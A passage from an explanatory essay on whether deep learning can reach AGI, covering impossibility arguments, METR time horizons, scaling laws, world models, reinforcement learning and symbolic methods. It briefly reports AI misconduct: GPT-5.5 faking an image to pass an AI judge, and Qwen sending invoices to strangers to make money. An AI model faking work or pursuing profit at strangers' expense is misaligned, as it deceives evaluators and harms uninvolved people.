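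Argon's 4% is strong evidence that deep learning doesn't force models to guess. Guessing is partly a habit that training can encourage. If a model gets a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", it should always guess, because it might be right. With a penalty for wrong answers, guessing is no longer always the best choice.

But AA-Omniscience tests only whether a model realises that it lacks a fact when asked for it. In open environments, an agent often has to think of the question too. For example, nobody asked Mona whether the café had a stove. A model that rarely guesses on factual questions may be no better at thinking of such questions itself.

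### Is the gap growing or closing?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they think how fast AI affects the world will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on changes in its capabilities.

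*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards Epoch applies to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with 65% of the available marks. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others. None met the standard for an Epoch employee, although GPT-6.2 Astra was by then proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

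An optimist can reply that gaps like this have closed before. In February, an Epoch researcher tried to get AI to do his own job, and it failed every task. By October, the best models scored about two-thirds of the marks on a wider set of tasks. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly from almost nothing, and ARC-AGI-3 went from looking hopeless to nearly solved in under six months. Both sides can be right, because the gap can grow while performance on open-ended tasks improves, if performance on checkable tasks improves faster.

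Open-ended tasks may also remain harder because reinforcement learning needs something to score the attempts. The Center for AI Safety found that an AI judge was a poor substitute for human evaluators on freelance projects. It had tuned the judge to match human decisions about older models, but the judge passed far too many projects by newer ones, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, when people passed only 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a 3D bathroom model that was badly malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file to discover this. An AI model trained on such a judge's scores could learn to produce better fakes. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so its scores might be somewhat useful in training, and judges should improve as models get better at using professional software.

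Profit would be harder to fake because it depends on real customers. But Fable's five businesses made only 11 sales in three days, while a program can score millions of attempts at a coding task in that time. When Bottleneck Labs told its agents to make as much money as they could, Qwen sent invoices to strangers.

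## Is there a proof that learning from data cannot produce AGI?

Some critics argue that learning from data, or running any algorithm at all, cannot in principle produce AGI, so no amount of data or training could close the gap between AI and people on open-ended tasks. A sound argument of this kind would outweigh any rise in benchmark scores, so the exact assumptions behind each argument matter.

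### A theorem about learning to behave like a person

In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues announced a formal proof that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They conclude that any AI systems people build in the near future will be "decoys" at best.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw examples that each pair a situation with something a person did in it. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program no longer than some limit *K* that satisfies:

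chance of a human-like response ≥ (human-like responses ÷ all possible responses) + ε

Suppose 5 of the 100 possible responses to a situation would be human-like. A random guess is right 5% of the time, and the program has to beat that by a margin of ε. If it takes *n* bits to describe a situation, a margin of 1/*n* is enough, so with 1,000 bits the program could pass by being right 5.1% of the time. Nobody would call such a program AGI, so if even this were out of reach, learning AGI from examples would be hopeless.

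A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no computer could solve large cases in a reasonable time. Suppose a computer does a billion steps per second, and the problem has size *n* = 100. A method that takes *n*³ steps finishes in a thousandth of a second, while one that takes 2^*n* steps needs about 40 trillion years. According to Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem, AI-by-Learning is NP-hard. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would also solve thousands of other problems for which nearly all computer scientists think no fast method exists.

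The proof is a reduction, which shows that anyone who could solve one problem could also solve another that is already known to be hard. The hard problem here, Perfect-vs-Chance, is to find out which of two cases holds for a source that produces strings of bits, each string labelled 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin.

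1. Suppose a machine could solve AI-by-Learning quickly, whatever source the examples came from.
2. Give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviour".
3. If a perfect short program exists, the machine has to return a program that beats chance. If no short program beats chance, it can't.
4. Test the returned program on fresh examples. If it gets 60% right, a perfect program exists. If it gets about 50% right, even after several tries, none does.

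The machine would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since that is impossible (if NP-hard problems have no fast solutions), the machine can't exist.

### Human behaviour is not just any data

The steps of the proof follow from one another, but the machine it describes is much more powerful than the one Dr Ingenia needs. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that her machine only has to learn from examples of human behaviour. The machine in the proof must be able to learn from any source a computer can sample quickly, including one that scrambles its labels with a cryptographic function.

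Guerzhoy shows the problem with the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for the photos in ImageNet", a well-known image collection. The same reasoning would then "prove" that no machine can learn to label those photos, yet neural networks learned to do so in 2012. It would also "prove" that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones, a task that takes a line or two of code.

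The proof does establish that every fast learner fails on some source of examples. Computer scientists have known this since the 1980s, and it resembles the no-free-lunch theorem. Making a school timetable is also NP-hard in general, but schools make one every year because real timetabling problems are not the hardest possible cases. Human behaviour is highly structured too. For example, chess players' moves obey the rules, and most sentences roughly follow a grammar.

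A defender of such a proof could look for human behaviour that really is unlearnable. For example, people can encrypt messages by hand with a secret random key, and no program could learn to predict the result without the key. But another person couldn't predict it either, so this is no obstacle to human-level AI.

To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically and show that it is hard to learn even for a learner with a suitable inductive bias. Neerlandistiek (2024), an online journal of Dutch studies, summarises the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models", and an inductive bias is such an assumption.

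Guerzhoy doesn't prove that human behaviour is learnable. Children are some evidence that it is, since they come to behave like the people around them within a few years. However, they don't learn from examples alone, so they are not a strict counterexample.

### Uses that nobody can list

A coffee mug lets a person drink, a mouse hide and an insect land. Renaudo, Zech and colleagues (2022), in *Computational models of affordance for robotics*, use this example to explain affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an object allows a particular agent to do. In the same year, Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman based an argument against AGI on affordances in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*:

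1. General intelligence requires finding and exploiting new affordances.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, because they depend on who is using it, for what purpose and together with what else.
3. An algorithm can't leave the space of possibilities it was given.
4. So only organisms can exploit new affordances, and AI that consists of algorithms can't become AGI.

The first two premises are plausible. A screwdriver can turn screws, open a paint tin or wedge a door, and no list of its uses would be complete. Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, argue that for this reason set theory can't describe affordances, so no theory built on it could deduce how life will evolve.

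The claim that an algorithm can't leave its space is much weaker. *Emergence of Organisms*, an earlier paper by Roli and Kauffman, describes hypothetical robots sweeping a floor that happens to have bumps near the charging sockets. One robot hits an obstacle and gets a dent that fits the bumps, which helps it reach the sockets faster. A program that stored only the robot's position and battery level could never represent the dent. But a network that receives raw signals from the wheels could learn that a certain jolt often comes just before a socket, even if nobody had defined "dent" or "bump" for it.

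A language model has far more possible outputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it can form 10^5,000 different texts of 1,000 tokens, including an explanation of every use of a screwdriver that can be explained in a page or two. The model is limited to these combinations of tokens, just as a person writing in English is limited to combinations of 26 letters. The difficulty is finding the useful texts among the useless ones.

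The lack of a complete list also doesn't mean that an algorithm can't find new items. No program can correctly list every computer program that runs forever, but software can easily prove that many of them do. Similarly, an algorithm could find as many uses for a screwdriver as people do, even if it couldn't find every possible use.

Published replies to Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman are hard to find. *Developing Intelligent Robots that Grasp Affordance* takes the opposite view without addressing their argument. It proposes a robot that would learn affordances by remembering what its actions did to objects, and says that the insights involved "must be computable" from such memories. That assumes what Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman deny, so settling the matter would take a working robot.

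Existing systems are better evidence. GPT-6 Astra invented its own shorthand and software for unfamiliar games, and Qwen found that a payment company's invoices could carry its advertising. That use of invoices is an affordance in Gibson's sense. However, scammers have sent fake invoices for years, so Qwen may have got the idea from its training data. Astra's shorthand may only have recombined familiar symbols, but most notations that people invent do the same, so this doesn't distinguish organisms from algorithms.

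Another strand of the argument is about goals. *Naturalizing relevance realization*, a later paper by Jaeger and others, holds that organisms set their own goals, and that no algorithm can fully capture how they pick out what is relevant to them. Unlike organisms, language models get their goals from training and from users, and don't have to keep themselves alive. But this difference rules out AGI only if the definition requires a system to choose its own goals. A system with the breadth of human cognitive ability could take its goals from someone else, as employees often do.

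Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make the related argument, in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, that human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no achievable model can capture, and that the same problem arises for models that have to act in open-ended environments. But acting well doesn't require a model that captures everything. Waymo's cars and human drivers both manage to drive through cities that nobody can predict in detail. Landgrebe and Smith also dismiss rising benchmark scores, partly because the answers may have leaked into the training data. Leaked answers are a fair concern for many benchmarks, but they can't explain the mathematical proofs of 2026.

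### Do errors compound?

Yann LeCun's best-known argument is specifically about models that generate one token at a time, because one mistake can spoil everything after it. If every token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course for good, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is:

(1 − *e*)^*n*

With *e* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, this is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. With *n* = 10,000, it is about one in 22,000. Better training can lower *e*, but as long as *e* is above zero, a long enough answer is almost certain to fail.

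Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but identifies three assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same for every token, errors are independent, and nothing can repair them. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

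Dropping the last assumption changes the result. Suppose a model that has gone wrong has a chance *c* of getting back on track at each step. The chance that it is on track then levels off at *c*/(*c* + *e*) instead of falling to zero. In the table, *e* stays at 0.001.

| Chance of repair at each step | On track after 1,000 steps | On track after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.1% | 57% | 50% |
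| 1% | 91% | 91% |
| 10% | 99% | 99% |

*Faith and Fate* (2023), a paper on the limits of transformers, derives the same expression as an upper limit on the chance of success. In that paper, recovery means reaching the right answer by luck, so *c* would usually be tiny. But a model that can run tests or use a proof checker can look for its errors. If each of the 17 million lines in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis had carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of an uncorrectable error, the chance of a correct proof would have been less than one in 10^7,000.

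Errors also aren't spread evenly. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that an answer's correctness depends mostly on a small share of key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connections. This makes long answers more reliable if key tokens become rarer as answers get longer, but not by itself. If an answer of 1,000 tokens has 50 key tokens, each with a 2% chance of being wrong, and the rest are always right, the whole answer is still correct only 36% of the time. If an answer of 10,000 tokens has only 100 key tokens, the chance that it is correct is 13% instead of one in 22,000. Arbuzov and colleagues suspect that the number of key tokens grows this slowly, but they haven't measured it.

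Dependence between errors can also make failure more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes a simple model in which errors left in the context raise the failure rate of every later step. If the rate starts at 0.1% and grows by 1% of itself per step, it reaches about 0.27% by step 100. The model is only an illustration, and its numbers are not fitted to data. Researchers have to measure whether real errors compound or get repaired.

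### How long a task can models finish?

METR, a research non-profit, has collected the best-known data on how AI agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. It measures or estimates how long skilled people take to do a task, usually in software, and then gives the same task to AI agents. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR stresses in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that this measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent runs.

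*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives GPT-4's time horizon as about 4 minutes, and METR puts GPT-5's at 2 hours 17 minutes. The horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026). But these doublings aren't equally difficult. Nguyen and Fithian find that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

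METR's chart ends in May 2026 with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. According to METR (2026), the results also depend more on statistical choices now that models can do most of the tasks, and one correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, noticed that these data roughly fit a version of LeCun's formula. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), he assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. On this assumption, GPT-4 had about a 16% chance of failing per minute of work, and GPT-5 about 0.5%. So even where errors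 compound, a model can handle much longer tasks if its error rate falls fast enough.

Ord's rule also predicts how much the horizon shrinks at higher reliability. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 32%, of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons were 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 25%, which is fairly close. But the figures reported for GPT-6 Astra are 70 minutes and 12 hours, a ratio of only 10%, whereas the rule would have predicted nearly four hours at 80%.

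Ord took the constant rate as a sign that agents were bad at recovering from their mistakes. People's success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so at a constant failure rate they would have completed about 6% of the 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%.

In January, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate change during a task. For every model, the rate appeared to fall as the task went on, and it appeared to fall faster for people. Ord then dropped the assumption that the rate is constant in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He added that nobody knows how long a task models can do with 99% reliability, because two curves that fit the data about equally well give estimates that differ by a factor of 20.

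### Slips or missing abilities?

Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that we can't tell from METR's curve whether the failure rate falls during a task. Suppose that at every task length, half the tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and half have one of 100 minutes, and that the failure rate never changes within a task. The agent completes 72% of the tasks that take 10 minutes. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, it would complete about 4% of those that take 100 minutes, but it actually completes 25%, nearly all from the easier half. The agent seems to get more reliable as it works only because some tasks were easier from the start.

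METR's repeated runs show that tasks differ a lot. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had an independent 50% chance of success on every run, the six runs METR normally does per task would all agree on only about 3% of tasks. Random slips therefore can't explain most of its failures. A defender of LeCun's formula could give each task its own error rate, but the formula would then amount to little more than the claim that the model can do some tasks and not others.

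Zhao also used repeated runs to look for changes in the failure rate within a task, and found no evidence that it falls. For five leading models in METR's older data, the rate seemed to rise, as it would if errors compounded. But that finding depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and the result was less consistent in the newer data. A rise could also mean that tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people. Telling these explanations apart would require testing agents on the same task at several lengths.

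LeCun may therefore be right that errors compound in some tasks, although his formula doesn't show that they must. Much depends on whether an agent can tell that something has gone wrong. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that newer agents were much better at adapting to their mistakes than GPT-4, which tended to repeat failed actions. But agents still struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to look for information. METR's tasks have clear goals that software can score, and an agent can usually rerun a test that fails. Mona couldn't do that with the café's three-year electricity contract, so METR's horizons probably overstate how long agents can work reliably in open environments.

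## If something is missing, what would supply it?

Agents still do worse when nobody can quickly score their work, and their weights stop changing when training ends. Researchers have proposed four main remedies, and most people who argue for one have a stake in it.

| Remedy | What it would change | Who has money in it |
|---|---|---|
| More scale | Only the amounts of computing power, data and parameters | OpenAI, Anthropic and others that pay for data centres |
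| Abstract world models | What the network predicts | Yann LeCun, through AMI Labs |
| Learning from experience | Where the training data comes from | David Silver, through Ineffable Intelligence |
| Symbolic programs | Part of the machinery itself | François Chollet, through Ndea |

### More scale

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its amount of training data. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted this one:

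loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because text isn't fully predictable. After "My favourite city is", for example, hundreds of words would make sense. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. DeepMind's estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, so ten times the parameters and ten times the data require a hundred times as much computation.

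| Parameters | Tokens | Computing power | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

Each hundredfold increase removes about half of the loss that can still be removed. Diminishing returns are therefore part of the scaling law and aren't evidence that it has failed. But the formula doesn't predict what a model can do at a given loss, so a small fall in loss might still bring a large gain in ability.

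By late 2024, headlines were announcing the end of scaling. GPT-4.5, a much larger model than GPT-4, disappointed many people in February 2025, and GPT-5 then used less computing power for pretraining than GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes this as a pause that happened because companies had found cheaper ways to improve their models and were short of chips. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that the next step on the old trend would have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them to serve users.

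### The loss record of 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published evidence that pretraining was improving again. *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the loss of OpenAI's models after pretraining, measured on a fixed set of text from the company's codebase that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which means it typically gave the correct next token a 37% chance. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. OpenAI began to get groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics when it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, which corresponds to a 47% chance.

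*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the pretraining losses in OpenAI's record of 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall of 0.06 would have taken nearly three years at the old rate and takes less than five months at the new one.

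Steady scaling with a fixed method can't explain this. If computing power grows by the same factor every year, the formula predicts that loss will fall a little less each year. So either computing power jumped or the methods improved, and probably both. OpenAI mostly credits long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models.

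gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research all at once, and had plenty of unused computing power to scale with. If that's right, part of the acceleration was catching up, and it may not last.

Progress in the slow years may also have been faster than it looks. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so such a change could hide some progress. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

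### Why scale doesn't get all the credit

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI in December with his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and some of those advanced the frontier. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), an earlier paper from outside the company, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a given model two years later takes one thirty-sixth of the computing power.

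Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. The figures in the next table are from Kaplan's post, as quoted in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
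| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, so nearly all of the 22-point gap between them did not come from better pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Scale still helped, since GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored ten points higher, though it scored 12 points lower than o3.

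*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates that, for models with downloadable weights, capability at a fixed pretraining loss has risen about half as fast as the best models have improved overall. The uncertainty range is wide, from 35% to 75%, and closed models may differ. Still, the estimate suggests that pretraining and later training both matter a lot.

The record therefore counts against the strict scaling claim, at least as an account of how AI has improved so far, because developers kept changing their methods. One change simply corrected a mistake. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, developers followed Kaplan's earlier scaling law until DeepMind's formula replaced it in 2022. The older law had led them to build models too large for their training data.

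But scale and algorithms are hard to separate. The advantage of transformers over LSTMs grows with scale, and Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many other innovations help small models little or even harm them. Researchers also need computing power to discover what works, which is why Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The improvements he credits are also improvements to deep learning, so they are not evidence that something else has to replace it.

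Scale would clearly be insufficient if loss kept falling as the formula predicts while some important ability stayed missing. Continual learning is the best candidate for that ability, because GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage on the ten-ability profile. The companies best placed to run this test have also spent the most in the hope that scaling will work.

### Predicting something simpler than pixels

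Suppose a video shows a car passing a tree. A model that predicts pixels also has to predict how every leaf will flutter, which is impossible. If the leaves cover more of the picture than the car does, they may account for most of its error, although they hardly matter to a driver. LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA, which predicts an abstract description of the scene. Meta's video version, V-JEPA, trains as follows:

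1. Software hides part of a video clip.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible part into lists of numbers, called embeddings.
3. A second encoder turns the complete clip into embeddings.
4. Another network, the predictor, uses the embeddings of the visible part to guess the second encoder's embeddings for the hidden part.
5. Gradient descent changes the first encoder and the predictor to make the guess more accurate.

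The loss is the distance between the guess and the second encoder's answer:

loss = |predictor(encoder(visible part), position of hidden part) − second encoder(hidden part)|

The encoders can leave out the fluttering leaves, because including something unpredictable would only raise the loss. But they could also leave out everything else. If both encoders gave the same numbers for every clip, the predictor would always be right and the system would have learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. V-JEPA avoids it by training only the first encoder directly and having the second encoder's weights slowly follow the first's as a moving average. This works well in practice, though nobody fully understands why. In 2025, Randall Balestriero and LeCun proposed a more principled remedy, an extra term in the loss that forces the embeddings to spread out.

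A robot also has to predict the effects of its own movements. For V-JEPA 2, Meta trained another predictor that takes the current embeddings and a movement of the robot's arm, and predicts the next embeddings. A person gives the system a picture of the goal. The program tries out many possible movements in the model, carries out the one that is predicted to bring the scene closest to the goal, checks the result and plans again. MuZero had already planned in this kind of abstract space in 2019, but it learned the space from rewards, whereas V-JEPA 2 learned mostly from videos.

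Meta tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that were not in its training data. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. It took about 16 seconds to plan each movement. Planning with Nvidia's Cosmos, a model that generates video, took about four minutes per movement, and every attempt at the same job failed. This is good evidence that abstract prediction makes planning faster. But Meta also supplied pictures of the intermediate steps, such as the gripper holding the cup, so the model didn't have to break the job into parts itself.

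LeCun's hopes rest in large part on building AI that can break down large goals. He left Meta in 2025 and started AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026. Transformer describes the company's aim as general world models that predict the effects of actions, in theory even for abstract goals such as launching a product in a new market. Published results from AMI Labs are hard to find, so the case for JEPA still depends mostly on the work at Meta.

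JEPA would extend deep learning but replace next-token prediction as the main way to learn about the world. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, argue that a system needs strong assumptions about the world to adapt quickly, and that world models are useful for planning and handling new tasks. Their argument supports world models in general, but it doesn't show that they have to be abstract or that language models can't learn them. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in its own shorthand, and Physical Intelligence's robots folded laundry in new homes without a JEPA.

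A fair test would train a JEPA and a generative model on the same videos with the same computing power, then have both plan in unfamiliar homes. If the JEPA stayed well ahead as both models grew, LeCun would have a strong case. The comparison with Cosmos wasn't a fair test because the two models differed in training data, size and design.

### Learning from experience instead of text

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton think the main problem is the training data. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that useful human text is running out, and that a system that imitates people can't discover what no person knows. A model trained on text from 300 years ago might reason about physics like Newton, but it would have to test its ideas against the world to get any further.

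Silver and Sutton want agents to learn over months or years from the results of their own actions, with rewards that come from the world. If an agent invents a cake recipe today, a person or a reward model might rate it just by reading it. They would have someone bake the cake and say how it tastes. If a user wants to get fitter, the reward could combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and the system could adjust the combination when the user is unhappy with the results.

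An agent with a goal that takes months can't wait until the end to learn. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s, lets it learn along the way by comparing its earlier estimate with a later one. For a journey, the rule is:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (time since then + estimated time left − old estimate)

Suppose an agent expects a delivery to take 30 minutes. After 5 minutes it finds that a road is closed and expects the delivery to take another 35. The error is 5 + 35 − 30 = 10 minutes. Before the delivery arrives, the agent can use a step size of 0.1 to raise its estimate for such trips to 31 minutes. Dopamine in the brain seems to signal a similar error, as neuroscientists found in the 1990s.

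Reinforcement learning has produced some of the strongest results in AI. Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by practising with a proof checker. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples, and its score on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. Later that year, Silver and his colleagues at DeepMind reported that a program had discovered a reinforcement learning rule that did better on Atari games than the rules people had designed.

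Broader measures also improved faster as companies adopted reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to grow almost twice as fast around April 2024. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* finds that the speed-up was mostly at OpenAI, and that Anthropic had a similar one in late 2025. The post suggests that Anthropic may have started large-scale training in reasoning later.

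However, an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* suggests this may be because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the tasks in recent reinforcement learning. If so, reinforcement learning mostly improves the skills that companies choose to train.

These results don't show that experience can replace human text. DeepSeek's model had already been trained on a huge amount of text before reinforcement learning began, as had every model behind the proofs of 2026. That training gives a model sensible things to try. A network with random weights would almost never write a working program, so it would get almost no reward to learn from. AlphaZero learned Go without human examples, but it had the exact rules and could play millions of games, whereas a model learning in the real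 world has no exact rules and can't practice nearly as many times.

Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which sought about $1 billion from investors in early 2026. Like LeCun, he would keep deep learning, and his proposal is the closest of the alternatives to what the large companies already do. Showing that something more is needed would require an agent that becomes broadly capable after starting with little or no human text, or one that keeps learning while in use and overtakes language models that don't keep learning.

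Rewards from the world can also go wrong. If Qwen had trained on income from the invoices it sent to strangers, it might have learned to send more. IT之家 reports that Kaplan similarly worries that badly designed rewards can teach agents to chase a score.

### Joining networks to symbolic programs

A symbolic program states its rules explicitly. The rule "if A is a parent of B, and B is a parent of C, then A is a grandparent of C" works for any three people, including those whose names are new to the program. Marcus's simple network lacked this kind of general rule when it failed to copy odd numbers. But someone has to write or find the rules, and a rule about parents won't help a program recognise a grandmother in a photo. Neuro-symbolic systems are designed to combine the strengths of symbolic programs and neural networks.

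One way to combine them, which Chollet favours, is to have a network guide a search for programs. Suppose a puzzle needs a program with five steps, and each step could be any of 100 operations. There are 100^5, or 10 billion, possible programs. If a network can narrow each step to five likely operations, only 5^5, or 3,125, remain, and a computer can test all of them against the examples. AlphaZero similarly uses a network to guide its search. Chollet and Mike Knoop founded Ndea in 2025 to develop this kind of program search, so both their company and their benchmark stand to benefit if it succeeds.

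AlexNot, the ARC solver that Case and Danger built without a neural network, shows how far symbols can get alone. It looks for the program that compresses a puzzle best, which means balancing two costs:

total cost = length of the program + length of a list of its mistakes

Suppose one program takes 20 bits to write down but gets three cells wrong, and each correction takes another 10 bits. The total is 50 bits, so AlexNot ranks it below a 35-bit program that makes no mistakes. Pattern-matchers for basic ideas such as movement and counting generate possible changes to the programs, and an evolutionary search keeps the best ones.

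AlexNot spends about 30 seconds per puzzle on an ordinary processor, and people can read every step of its reasoning. Its score of 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles is remarkable for so little computation. But its designers could study those puzzles, so their comparison with the best private scores of 2025 is too generous. A variant also recovered known equations in physics, biology and business from small amounts of noisy data, so the method isn't limited to coloured grids.

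Combining AlexNot with NVIDIA's network improved on the network's score, which matters more to the argument. But a larger language model might have solved the extra puzzles too, since GPT-5.6 did far better than the combination, though at a far higher cost. AlexNot is therefore better evidence that symbols save money than that they are necessary. Case and Danger don't want a return to purely symbolic AI, and Claude helped them with the code.

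In one sense, leading systems already combine neural networks with symbolic methods. An agent that writes and runs Python is a network using a symbolic tool, and so is a model that sends its proofs to Lean. Marcus has counted such tools as a vindication, and he has a point, because ordinary code is the kind of explicit procedure he said was missing. But the models learned to write that code through ordinary training, without anyone having to build symbols into the network, so the combination adds to deep learning rather than replacing it.

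The stronger claim is that the symbols have to be built into the system itself. To support it, such a system would have to beat language models that use code tools on unfamiliar tasks, at the same cost and without special preparation by its designers. Chen's winning ARC-AGI-2 entry doesn't meet that standard, because her team built it for the competition.

### Would a new paradigm mean a long wait?

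In May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander argued in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that even if one of these alternatives is necessary, AGI isn't necessarily far away. He applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. The transformer arrived nine years ago, so he expects an equally important advance in about nine more years. He expects to wait 16 years for an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010.

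His numbers fit a simple formula. If *T* years have passed since the last advance, then:

chance that the next one takes more than *t* years = *T* ÷ (*T* + *t*)

| Size of the advance | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer (*T* = 9) | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning (*T* = 16) | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander emphasises the 25% column, because three to five years is about as long as many people who believe in language models expect AGI to take. He also argues that a new idea would spread faster than the transformer did, because most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and companies now have the computing power.

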